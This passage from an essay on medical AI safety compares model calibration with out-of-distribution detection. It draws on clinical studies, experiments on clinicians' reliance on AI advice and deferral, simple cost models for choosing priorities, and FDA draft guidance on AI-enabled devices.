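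A detector with an AUROC of 0.83 can still miss many rare cases. If the scores of both groups followed normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that flagged 5% of common cases would catch about 38% of rare ones. Detection was better for conditions that could cause death or permanent harm if left untreated, with an AUROC of 0.892. Under the same assumptions, the detector would catch about 54% of these, but the study included only 64 such cases.

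Rare conditions make up about 217 of every 1,000 cases in the whole collection, and a model that always names a common condition gets all of them wrong. With 76.3% accuracy on the common conditions, it also gets about 186 of the other 783 cases wrong. A perfect out-of-distribution detector could prevent at most about 54% of these errors. In the rest, the model confuses conditions it was trained on, and accurate probabilities would help a doctor more.

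Roy and colleagues assigned a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0.5 to referring a common case, and 0 to referring a rare case. The total penalty was lowest when the ensemble caught 92% of the rare cases. If the scores are normally distributed, that would also mean flagging about half of the common cases. Referring so many cases looks attractive partly because rare cases make up 44% of the test set.

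| Policy | Cost per case, test set | Cost per case, whole collection |
|---|---|---|
| Answer every case | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Refer every case | 0.28 | 0.39 |

In the test set, sending everyone to a dermatologist incurs half the penalty of using the model for everyone. With the original mix of patients, the two policies incur almost the same penalty. All wrong answers also carry the same penalty, so mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole counts no more than confusing two rashes.

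### Unfamiliar patients in intensive care

In intensive-care records, a detector has to identify unusual combinations of laboratory values and vital signs. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, using 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital and 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States. They left certain groups out of the training data, such as patients with epilepsy, patients with thyroid disorders or those admitted for planned treatment, and then checked whether the models' predictions were less certain for these groups.

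Almost none of the methods could tell patient groups left out of training from familiar patients. The methods included ensembles, Bayesian networks and a network calibrated with temperature scaling. Newborns were the one group that models detected, and they differed from the training patients on the largest share of the measurements. In another test, the researchers multiplied one randomly chosen measurement by up to 10,000. For most methods, detection got worse as the error grew and fell well below chance, so a grossly corrupted record would have made the model more confident. This is consistent with what Ulmer and Cinà later proved, that common uncertainty measures level off when a single variable becomes extreme.

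It is unclear how much harm the missed groups would suffer. A model trained without thyroid patients may still predict their risk of death well, in which case failing to flag them does no harm. The corrupted measurements are a more convincing example of harm that detection could prevent, though a simple check for impossible values would catch the worst of them.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) followed the advice that came from these failures and tested models that estimate how probable a record is, rather than how uncertain a prediction is. They used records from an Amsterdam hospital, where the task was to predict whether patients leaving intensive care would die or have to return. The best detector was a flow model, which learns a reversible transformation of the data into a simple distribution. Its AUROC was 0.97 to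 0.98 for detecting patients on drugs that support blood pressure and above 0.90 for COVID-19 patients. Three simpler models scored above 0.70 on COVID-19.

Some of these results are weak evidence about safety. The detector was trained on data from patients' last day in intensive care, and staff already know that a patient still on a ventilator isn't ready to leave. COVID-19 is a better test, since a new disease is the kind of case a detector is meant to flag. However, the flow model also scored above 0.90 on patients who were only suspected of having COVID-19. It may have been responding to severe breathing problems in general, or to differences in how the hospital collected these records.

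The two studies disagree less than it seems. Density models also failed on most of the groups that Ulmer and colleagues left out, though less badly than the other models. Most of the Amsterdam groups were much sicker than the training patients, which made them easier to detect. Zadorozhny and colleagues recommend that each hospital build its own test groups from patients its model was never meant to cover, and have doctors check which measurements caused the highest scores. A detector that flags a patient for unusual blood pressure is easier to trust than one that reacts to a change in how often nurses record it.

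### Errors on familiar images

Most patients have conditions that appeared in the model's training data, and the model still misclassifies some of their images. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six kinds of medical image, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and the American retina photographs. Several of the scores came from methods that earlier studies had reported to improve calibration or OOD detection. None was consistently better than plain softmax confidence at separating errors from correct predictions.

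This seems to conflict with the retina studies, in which the dropout ensemble left fewer errors after referral. The results differ mainly because the researchers measured different things. Bernhardt and colleagues deliberately chose measures that, unlike AURC, don't improve just because an ensemble makes fewer errors before any cases are referred.

The figures from Band and colleagues for American photographs can be used to separate the benefit of fewer errors from that of better ranking. With half of the cases referred, the ordinary network's error rate was 4.1% and the dropout ensemble's was 2.2%. If the ensemble had ranked its errors only as well as the ordinary network did, its rate would have been about 3.0%. So more than half of the improvement came from making fewer errors, and the rest came from ranking them better.

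For patients similar to those in the training data, neither a lower calibration error nor a higher out-of-distribution detection score is good evidence that a model will refer the right cases. A hospital has to use its own labelled images to test whether the model ranks its wrong predictions as less certain than its correct ones.

### Risk models used in hospitals and clinics

The clearest harm from poor calibration comes from models that predict risk rather than diagnose disease. Of the two British heart models described earlier, the one that overestimated risk would have selected nearly twice as many men for treatment as the other. Recalibration could have prevented the extra treatment by lowering the reported risks. An OOD detector would have had little to flag, because the extra men had no rare disease or unusual scan.

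Many American hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, about 7% of which involved sepsis. They found poor calibration and an AUROC of 0.63, whereas the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

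About 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, compared with about 5% of those without one. Reporting these two figures would have given doctors an accurate idea of what an alert meant, and might have prevented some needless worry or false reassurance. But recalibration that keeps patients in the same order cannot move a sick patient above a healthy one. A lower threshold would have found more of the missed patients but caused many more false alarms. Most of the harm came from weak discrimination between patients with and without sepsis, which neither calibration nor out-of-distribution detection directly fixes.

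An out-of-distribution detector might have shown that the Michigan patients differed from those used to build the model. The validation doesn't show whether it would have, because the model is proprietary and outsiders had no training data for comparison. Even if a detector had flagged many patients, the hospital would still have needed to know whether the model did worse on them than on the others.

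### Evidence on both properties in the same model

Few studies measure enough to compare calibration with out-of-distribution detection. *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* (Kurz, Hauser and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 22 studies published between 2016 and 2021. According to its summary table, nine reported how performance changed as the model answered fewer cases, six reported a measure of calibration, and only one reported both. Band and colleagues are unusual in reporting calibration error, detection scores and referral results for the same networks. All three were needed to show that the model that best detected severe retinopathy was the worst one to use.

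The other studies leave larger gaps. Ulmer and colleagues and Zadorozhny and colleagues mainly measured whether a model could recognise unfamiliar patients, not how many wrong predictions flagging those patients would have prevented. Bernhardt and colleagues studied errors on known conditions, so their results don't cover new ones. Referral curves like those of Filos and colleagues combine all causes of error, so they can show that referral works but not whether the errors came from ambiguous images or unfamiliar ones.

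The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) lists seven ways a medical image can differ from the training data, including scan type, angle, image quality, disease and patient group. A study that recorded which of these applied to each error could show which errors a detector would have prevented. A detector should flag a child's chest X-ray sent to a model built for adults, but slightly different contrast from a new scanner may only require recalibration.

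Research from 2025 and 2026 has so far changed this picture less than hoped. Sonune, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, reviewed 125 studies of skin-lesion software and found that impressive results usually came from carefully selected images and from test sets split off from the training collection. They treat a high AUROC without calibration or subgroup results as weaker evidence for clinical use. Results from such internal test sets can be badly misleading, as in the kidney-disease study described earlier, where the hit rate fell sharply on patients from another source.

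These newer results strengthen the case for testing a model at the hospital that will use it, but they don't show whether calibration or detection matters more. Finding out would take a prospective study in which doctors record, for each wrong prediction, whether the patient's condition was one the model could predict and whether the reported probability would have led to the wrong treatment.

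## What people do with a probability and with a referral

The argument for calibration assumes that a doctor reads the probability and weighs it against the harm of each mistake, while the argument for flagging assumes that someone competent takes over the flagged case. Kelly relies on both assumptions but tests neither. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, 22 of 23 health professionals agreed that they needed to know how uncertain a model was. But experiments suggest that people often use this information badly, and that a referral can change how they treat a patient.

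### Probabilities that doctors underuse

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave professional radiologists a model's predicted probabilities of conditions such as pneumonia. On average, the radiologists did no better with these than without them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) notes that the radiologists had been told the scores were well calibrated, yet many overrode confident predictions with their own less accurate judgements.

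Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the model's prediction too little weight and wrongly treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, and a radiologist sees a shadow that is nine times as common in patients who have it. The odds rise from 1:9 to 1:1, so the probability is 50%. The model bases its prediction on the same shadow and also reports 50%. The probability should stay at 50%, but a radiologist who counts the shadow twice arrives at odds of 9:1, or 90%, which is badly miscalibrated even though the radiologist's first estimate and the model's prediction were both calibrated.

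*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that dermatologists also made little use of a model's advice. In 1,384 cases their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, but they switched to the advice in only 139. In another 569 cases their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, and they changed their answer in 82. Following the advice every time would have gained 1,384 correct answers and lost 569.

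People seem much less likely to adopt a model's answer when they are confident in their own. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) were right 49.8% of the time after seeing a model's answers, although the researchers had told them the model was usually right about 76% of the time. Each extra point of confidence in their own answer lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting one by 42%.

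### Probabilities that people trust too much

Other experiments found the opposite problem. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong rating from an AI system. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time when the AI's rating was wrong, compared with 79.7% when it was right. For very experienced readers, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%. The dermatologists had committed to an answer before they saw any advice, which may partly explain why they were much harder to mislead.

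An uncertainty score does not reliably prevent this. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw a model's classifications of blood cells and its uncertainty. They agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. However, the model had reported low uncertainty for some of these classifications, so the score was partly at fault.

A confusing display can also cancel the benefit of calibrating a probability. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a model's help. The program showed the model's certainty as |2p − 1|, where p is the probability of arthritis. A probability of 75% appeared as 50%, which a student could easily mistake for an even chance of arthritis.

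How much the model helped also depended on who had labelled the X-rays. Judged by the labels in the public collection, it raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A panel of radiologists graded 23 of the 50 images as indeterminate, and on the other 27 accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a rise that was not statistically significant.

Hospital records in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) show that radiologists who used a model to look for blood clots in the lungs accepted its negative results more readily than its positive ones. Over time they disagreed with it much less often, perhaps because they had learned when it was right or because they had stopped checking.

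### Learning to correct a miscalibrated model

If doctors could learn to adjust for a model's overconfidence themselves, recalibration would matter less. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to do this, using 200 participants recruited online. Participants briefly saw moving dots of different colours, then a model's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with the model's confidence in that answer. They judged whether the answer was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the model's confidence could help them judge.

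| Model's confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that turns the reported confidence c into the accuracy v that a person expects:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

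After each answer, people adjust w, which multiplies the log-odds, and b, which is added to them. When b is zero and w is 1/T, the adjustment is temperature scaling. When w is 1, b shifts the log-odds by a constant, as in the correction for a change in prevalence. Most participants managed these adjustments, but 44% of those in the reversed condition never learned to do much better than chance.

The results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence about calibration than they seem. Even the standard confidence was far from calibrated, since the distributions Li and Steyvers used imply that an answer reported at 60% confidence was right about 96% of the time. Participants only had to find the cut-off between right and wrong answers, whereas a doctor with a treatment threshold of 10% has to know whether a reported 8% is really 15%. A doctor may also wait months for the true diagnosis, or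 never learn it for patients who went home, and would have to start learning again after each change of camera or model.

### What changes when a model defers

Studies of referral usually combine a model's answers with decisions doctors made on their own. This assumes that doctors who know a model has declined to answer will decide as they would without it. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption with 198 people who looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Each person judged 80 photographs that the model had referred, and the researchers varied what they told people about the model. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about exactly half of them. The table shows how often people were right. The figures in the last column are calculated from averages in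 the study.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the referral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Message that the model had deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

The message alone improved accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, perhaps because people expected a difficult photograph and looked more carefully. Showing the prediction made them less accurate. When they saw a wrong prediction without the message, they were right only 41.9% of the time, compared with about 51% in the other conditions.

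Kompa and colleagues argue that abstention should draw attention to uncertainty, and that the doctor could still see the model's output. In the Serengeti experiment, people shown both the abstention message and the model's output did about as well as with no information, and worse than with the message alone. Bondi and colleagues don't expect this pattern to hold for every task or level of expertise, so a hospital would have to test the message with and without the output.

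A larger study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), found a more worrying effect. In it, 259 clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease, any of which might be present. One group saw all of the model's predictions. For the other group, the program withheld the wrong ones and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the decisions for which the program would withhold a prediction.

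| | Correct decisions | Untreated, when the condition was present | Treated, when it was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld, with message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the increase in unnecessary treatment, but none of the increase in missed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Clinicians may also have thought first of the conditions for which they could see a prediction. Missed treatment may harm these patients more than unnecessary treatment, so a referral could leave them worse off than if the hospital had no model.

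Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, and the study was too small to separate these explanations. The program also used the true diagnoses to select which predictions to withhold. A real detector would miss some wrong predictions and withhold more correct ones.

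### Learning when a clinician does better

Chow's rule refers a case when the model is uncertain, whether or not the doctor would do better. Learning to defer also uses past cases to estimate whether the doctor would do better. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe such a system, CoDoC, in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. For each past case, it needs the model's confidence score z, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis.

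The hospital chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 for detecting disease, which leaves 1 − λ for avoiding false alarms. Suppose the model's score z counts as a positive result. A clinician can improve on it only by clearing healthy patients, but may also clear sick ones by mistake. CoDoC therefore refers the case if

$$(1-\lambda)\,P(z,\ \text{cleared} \mid \text{healthy}) > \lambda\,P(z,\ \text{cleared} \mid \text{sick})$$

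where "cleared" means that the clinician would find no disease. The rule for negative results is the mirror image. Suppose that, for scores in a certain range, clinicians would clear 5% of all healthy women and 2% of all women with cancer. With λ at 0.5, CoDoC refers these cases, because 0.025 is more than 0.010. With λ at 0.8 it keeps the model's answer, because 0.010 is less than 0.016.

CoDoC doesn't need a calibrated score, since it learns from past cases what each value means. On British mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% compared with the usual reading by two radiologists, while detecting as many cancers and cutting the clinical workload by 66%. It also worked on American mammograms from a population that the underlying model had not seen, but only after the researchers tuned it on 8,783 labelled examinations from that population.

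For chest X-rays from a tuberculosis programme in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial models. Dvijotham and colleagues then trained the system on the test answers to see how much any referral rule based on the confidence score could achieve. Even this gave almost no improvement for the two strongest models. Doctors may still have judged some cases better than these models did, but the score could not be used to identify those cases.

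All of these results combine a model's scores with decisions that doctors had already made. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the settings as "hypothetical". The doctors didn't know that a model had referred a case to them, so the results don't include the kind of change that Jabbour and colleagues found. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that a similar system for liver scarring reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%. At such rates, radiologists would see a very different mix of cases from the one the system learned from. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, warn that automating routine cases leaves doctors with only the hardest ones and may erode their skills, though this is their opinion, not an experimental result.

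### Flags that staff stop reading

Alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss warnings after too many false ones, is an obvious risk for OOD detectors because most of their flags may be false when unfamiliar inputs are rare. In the earlier example based on the GRAM detector, a loose threshold produced 559 flags, 64 of them correct, and a strict one produced 144, 45 of them correct. If staff respond to the longer list by examining only half of its flags, they find about 32 unfamiliar inputs, fewer than the 45 they would find by examining every flag from the strict threshold. The loose threshold finds more only if staff examine more than about 70% of its flags.

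Nobody knows what that share would be for an OOD detector in a hospital. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) found that online participants trusted a health prediction less when it came with a low score for similarity to the training data. But a short session can't show how a doctor responds to the thousandth flag, and the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues saw only six cases with a model. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) used data from a deployed chest X-ray tool to estimate the workload if a program flagged cases in which a radiologist would probably disagree with the model. It concluded that the balance between safety and workload would be acceptable if the program raised fewer false flags. This estimate covers workload but not attention, which might fall well before doctors ran out of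 time.

### The doctor's own accuracy on referred cases

A referral prevents an error only if the person who receives the case gets it right. In the example of 100 lesions, the model makes 19 errors, 8 of them on the 20 lesions it is least sure about. If a dermatologist misjudges 2 of those 20, referring them lowers the total to 13 errors. If the dermatologist misjudges 7, the total is 18, only one fewer than without referrals. A doctor's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well they will judge the referred cases, because those cases are not typical.

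In the Serengeti experiment, people who didn't see the model's prediction were right about 66.3% of the photographs that the model had classified correctly, but only 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than guessing. Some photographs, such as those of a distant animal in tall grass, are hard for both people and models. Referring the cases in which a model has low confidence tends to select ones like these, so better calibration would not necessarily make the referrals more useful.

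Cases unfamiliar to the model may be different, because they may be routine for a doctor. Most dermatologists, for example, have seen many seborrheic keratoses. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) cites work by Liu and colleagues suggesting that people and models are more likely to do better together on OOD inputs, because the model is less accurate on them. It also cites an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied on a model more for OOD inputs, despite its lower accuracy. If doctors do the same, they can't be expected to notice cases unfamiliar to the model without help, which is a reason to flag them.

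But some conditions are unfamiliar to the doctor too. In the skin-lesion contest described earlier, expert dermatologists did much better than the algorithms on diagnoses missing from the training data, but they still got about three in four of those images wrong. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes a system that sends OOD cases to a person. The system adjusts the detector's threshold because the algorithm may still do better than the person on inputs only slightly outside the training data. That adjustment requires cases where both the algorithm's and the person's performance are known, and a hospital has none for a condition it has never seen.

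None of these experiments compared the decisions doctors make when they have a calibrated probability, an OOD flag or no model, for patients whose conditions are missing from the model's training data. Until one does, the number of unfamiliar cases a detector catches is only an upper limit on the number of errors it prevents.

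## How the cost of errors should set the priority

A hospital that can afford only one improvement has to estimate whether better calibration or better out-of-distribution detection would prevent more harm. The answer depends on how often unfamiliar inputs arrive, how much harm results when the classifier gets them wrong, and how effective each improvement would be.

### A simple model

Let u be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, H the harm of accepting one of them, and R the cost of referring it to a person. Suppose a better detector raises the share of unfamiliar inputs it catches by D, while flagging the same share of familiar ones as before. Suppose also that better calibration would improve decisions enough to save an average loss of L per familiar case. The gains per case are

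$$\text{detection: } u\,D\,(H-R), \qquad \text{calibration: } (1-u)\,L$$

Each extra unfamiliar input the detector catches replaces a harm of H with a cost of R. The calibration formula leaves out the few familiar cases the detector flags, where a doctor takes over and the model's probability matters less.

For example, let R be 1, H 50, D 0.2 and L 0.05. A D of 0.2 could describe a detector that catches 60% of unfamiliar inputs instead of 40%. An L of 0.05 could mean that miscalibration leads to the wrong treatment for one patient in ten, at an average extra cost of half a referral. The two gains are equal when

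$$u = \frac{L}{L + D(H-R)} = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 9.8} \approx 0.5\%$$

Calibration prevents more harm when the share of unfamiliar inputs is below this threshold, and detection prevents more when it is above. The table compares two uses with the same error costs but different shares of unfamiliar inputs.

| Use | Unfamiliar inputs | Gain from calibration, per 10,000 cases | Gain from detection, per 10,000 cases |
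|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital risk score | 0.1% | 500 | 98 |
| Public skin-photo tool | 5% | 475 | 4,900 |

The risk score uses patients' ages and laboratory values from the hospital's own records, so it rarely receives unusual inputs, whereas anyone can send the photo tool a picture of anything. Even 5% may be too low for a tool trained only on common conditions, since rare conditions made up about a fifth of the teledermatology cases described earlier.

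### How each quantity changes the answer

The next table changes one quantity at a time and shows the share of unfamiliar inputs at which the two gains are equal.

| Change | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| H = 10 | 2.7% |
| H = 500 | 0.05% |
| D = 0.05 | 2.0% |
| D = 0.5 | 0.2% |
| L = 0.005 | 0.05% |
| L = 0.5 | 4.9% |
| R = 10 | 0.6% |
| R = 40 | 2.4% |

A tenfold rise in H has about the same effect as a tenfold fall in L. The harm from a referral, R, makes little difference until it approaches H. If R is as large as H, detection has no benefit, because the referral does as much harm as the mistake it prevents.

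D and L measure what an improvement would add to the present system, so the priority can change after the first improvement. A hospital that has just recalibrated its model has little to gain from further calibration, so detection may come first even if unfamiliar inputs are rare. But if no available detector can tell keratoses from melanomas, D is close to zero, and a large H does not raise detection's priority.

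The priority also depends on how much work each method takes. Temperature scaling needs only labelled cases that the developer probably already has, while a good detector may take months to build and test. In the skin-photo example, detection gains about ten times as much as calibration, so calibration is still worth doing first if a detector would take more than ten times as long.

A hospital without any detector faces a further cost. The model compares two detectors with the same false-flag rate, but a first detector brings false flags of its own. If it catches a share d of unfamiliar inputs and flags a share a of familiar ones, its net gain per case is

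$$u\,d\,(H-R) - (1-u)\,a\,R$$

Suppose a detector catches 50% of unfamiliar inputs (d) and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones (a). Per 10,000 cases, adding it to the hospital risk score gains 245 from the unfamiliar inputs it catches and loses about 500 on needless referrals. The detector therefore does more harm than good for the risk score, although the loss would be smaller if doctors corrected some of the model's errors on the familiar cases referred to them. For the skin-photo tool, the same detector would gain 12,250 and lose 475.

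The model also assumes that a referral removes the whole harm. If referral did this for only a quarter of unfamiliar cases, the gain from catching each one would fall from 49 to 0.25 × 50 − 1 = 11.5. The break-even share would rise to about 2%, though detection would still come first for the skin-photo tool. Calibration also helps less if doctors don't act on the corrected probabilities. If they act on only half of them, as the experiments with radiologists suggest they might, L is about half as large.

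### Rare disasters, scarce experts and an unknown u

H is an average, and a few inputs may account for most of it. Suppose 1% of unfamiliar inputs cause a harm of 4,000 and the rest cause a harm of 10, so that H is still about 50. Catching 20% more of the mild cases gains 1.8 per unfamiliar input, while catching 20% more of the dangerous ones gains 8. Developers should therefore test a detector separately on the most harmful conditions, because its average detection rate is a poor guide to how well it detects them.

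An average also treats one disaster with a harm of 4,000 as no worse than 4,000 referrals. Many people would disagree, especially when the disaster involves deaths. They could instead set a maximum probability of disaster and look for the cheapest system that stays below it, which is roughly what aviation regulators do.

The better detector sends dermatologists 100 more unfamiliar photographs per 10,000. If they have no free appointments, each referral delays another patient, and R should include the harm of that delay. If this raises R to 40, the gain from detection falls from 4,900 to 1,000.

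The hardest quantity to estimate is usually u. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 90% chance that u is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 5%. The average is 0.59%, slightly above the break-even share, so detection has the higher expected gain (578 per 10,000 cases, against 497 for calibration) even though calibration would probably turn out to be the better choice. If the hospital could learn u before deciding, its expected gain would be

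$$0.9 \times 499.5 + 0.1 \times 4900 \approx 940$$

Estimating u, the share of unfamiliar inputs, is therefore worth up to about 360 per 10,000 cases, and it may take little work. A doctor checking 200 randomly chosen inputs would expect to find about ten unfamiliar ones if u were 5%, and would most likely find none if it were 0.1%. Such a check works less well for conditions that are hard to recognise from the input alone, since the doctor might miss them too.

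### Four settings compared

R and H depend on what happens when the classifier declines to answer, and L depends on whether anyone considers the probability it reports. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues describe rejecting a prediction as transferring responsibility from the classifier to the system around it. If a car's classifier rejects its prediction for a road sign, the car might check its GPS data or ask the driver to take over. They add that rejections must be reasonably rare, because a classifier that avoids errors by rejecting everything is useless.

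| Setting | Output | Safe fallback | Improve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive-drug risk score | A number for doctor and patient to weigh | Yes, a decision without the score | Calibration |
| Sepsis alarm | An action | Only if staff check the patient | Separation of sick from healthy patients |
| Image triage, every scan read | An order of reading | Yes, the usual reading | Ranking of urgent scans |
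| Image triage, some scans never read | An action | Yes, a radiologist | Detection |
| Runway detection | A position that other software uses | Other instruments or a new approach | Accuracy, then operating limits and detection |

**Preventive drugs.** A doctor and patient have time to discuss a ten-year risk of heart disease. Patients differ in the risk at which they would accept a daily pill, so the predicted risk has to be accurate over a range of thresholds. The British heart model that overestimated risk would have selected 96 more of every 1,000 men for treatment than the other model. If each extra treatment did on average half as much harm as a referral, L would be 0.048, almost the value in the example. Unfamiliar patients are in less danger here than with the skin-photo tool, since the doctor can notice something odd and can change the prescription later. With H at 5 and the other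 values unchanged, detection would come first only if more than about 6% of patients were unfamiliar. A simple check that age, blood pressure and cholesterol lie within the range of the original data might catch many of them.

A sepsis alarm either sounds or stays silent, so calibration matters mainly at the chosen cut-off. When the system cannot assess a patient, it should notify staff, who should then check the patient more often. Staying silent would be unsafe, because patients with sepsis can get worse within hours and staff may take silence as reassurance.

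Judging by the figures from Michigan, neither improvement should come first. In 10,000 hospital stays like those in the study, about 700 would involve sepsis, and the alarm would miss about 470 of them. If 1% of patients were unfamiliar to the model and developed sepsis at the usual rate, only seven of these unfamiliar patients would have sepsis, so even a perfect OOD detector could prevent at most seven of the 470 misses. Recalibration would not find the missed patients either, so the hospital would probably do better to look for a more accurate model.

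**Image triage.** Some programs move urgent-looking scans to the top of a radiologist's list. The radiologist still reads every scan, so a mistake causes a delay but not necessarily a missed diagnosis. If H is 3 and 1% of scans are unfamiliar, the better detector gains only 40 per 10,000 scans. Calibration gains even less, since a correction that keeps the scans in the same order doesn't change the list. A program that removes normal-looking scans from the list can do much more harm. With H at 50, the same detector gains 980 per 10,000 scans. The fallback is also easy to arrange, because the hospital can return any flagged scan to the ordinary list.

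Nobody has time to weigh a probability for each image during a landing. The runway-detection network that Dario and colleagues tested reports a runway only if its confidence is at least 0.695, a cut-off they chose to balance missed runways against false ones. Rescaling the confidences and moving the cut-off to match would not change which images it reports as containing a runway. Calibration would matter more if the navigation software combined the camera's estimate with those from other sensors and weighted each by its reported uncertainty.

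In that experiment, the network was wrong on 17.7% of the images that the three monitors accepted. If an error is 50 times as bad as a rejected image, accepting an image is on average 8.9 times as bad as rejecting it, so the aircraft should ignore the network. Using the network with the three monitors is better than both using it without them and not using it at all only if an error is between about four and six times as bad as a rejection.

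These figures may exaggerate the danger, because Dario and colleagues counted a detection as correct only if the predicted box and the true one overlapped by at least 70%, whereas most applications require 50%. But small errors can matter in this task. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026), an error of more than two pixels can throw off a distant aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres.

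A pilot can usually fall back on other instruments or abandon the approach and try again. That is a reasonable response to a few rejected images, but fog can affect every image in an approach. A system with a tolerable average rejection rate may therefore work on clear days but be unavailable in fog, when the pilot most wants help.

### What the FDA asks for

In the United States, the most relevant document is the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), in which the agency recommends what manufacturers should submit before they sell a medical device that uses AI. The draft is not binding. In October 2026 the FDA made finalising it a priority for the next 12 months, as Taylor reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

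The draft treats calibration mostly as a question about risk scores. Under the draft, manufacturers should explain any calibration of the model's output and how they chose any thresholds, and devices that predict the course of a disease may need a calibration analysis. The draft lists calibration plots and decision curves among the suitable methods for a continuous risk score, and measures such as sensitivity and specificity for a yes-or-no output. The preventive-drug score and the sepsis alarm differ in roughly the same way.

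To address unfamiliar inputs, the FDA wants the labelling to name the compatible scanners or other devices and describe known limitations, such as a training set with only a few patients who had a rare form of a disease. Where the risk justifies it, manufacturers should also test how well the device performs when its inputs change in foreseeable ways.

After the device is on sale, a monitoring plan may cover changes in prevalence, patient groups, input data and user behaviour, as well as corrupted records. Monitoring can detect a change in a hospital's patients, which is necessary for correcting for prevalence, but it does not by itself protect the first patient with an unknown condition. The agency generally does not require a plan for devices marketed on the basis of equivalence to an existing device. It may require a plan for new types of device, and can make one a condition of approval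 for devices that go through its full approval process.

The draft also contains a warning that applies to any detector that removes cases before the model sees them. In its example, two phone apps for skin disease use the same diagnostic model, but one discards more photographs as "low quality". That app may look more accurate only because it has discarded the difficult cases. The remedy is to report how many cases each app drops and to repeat the analysis counting every dropped case as an error. The numbers below are invented.

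| App | Photographs | Discarded | Correct | Accuracy on the rest | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 200 | 720 | 90% | 72% |
| B | 1,000 | 50 | 817 | 86% | 82% |

App A might still be safer if every discarded photograph leads to an appointment with a dermatologist, but App B is probably better if users give up.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final. Under such a plan, a manufacturer describes changes to a model in advance and can then make them without a new application for each. Recalibration for a new prevalence looks like a good candidate, because it adjusts a few constants without changing the network.

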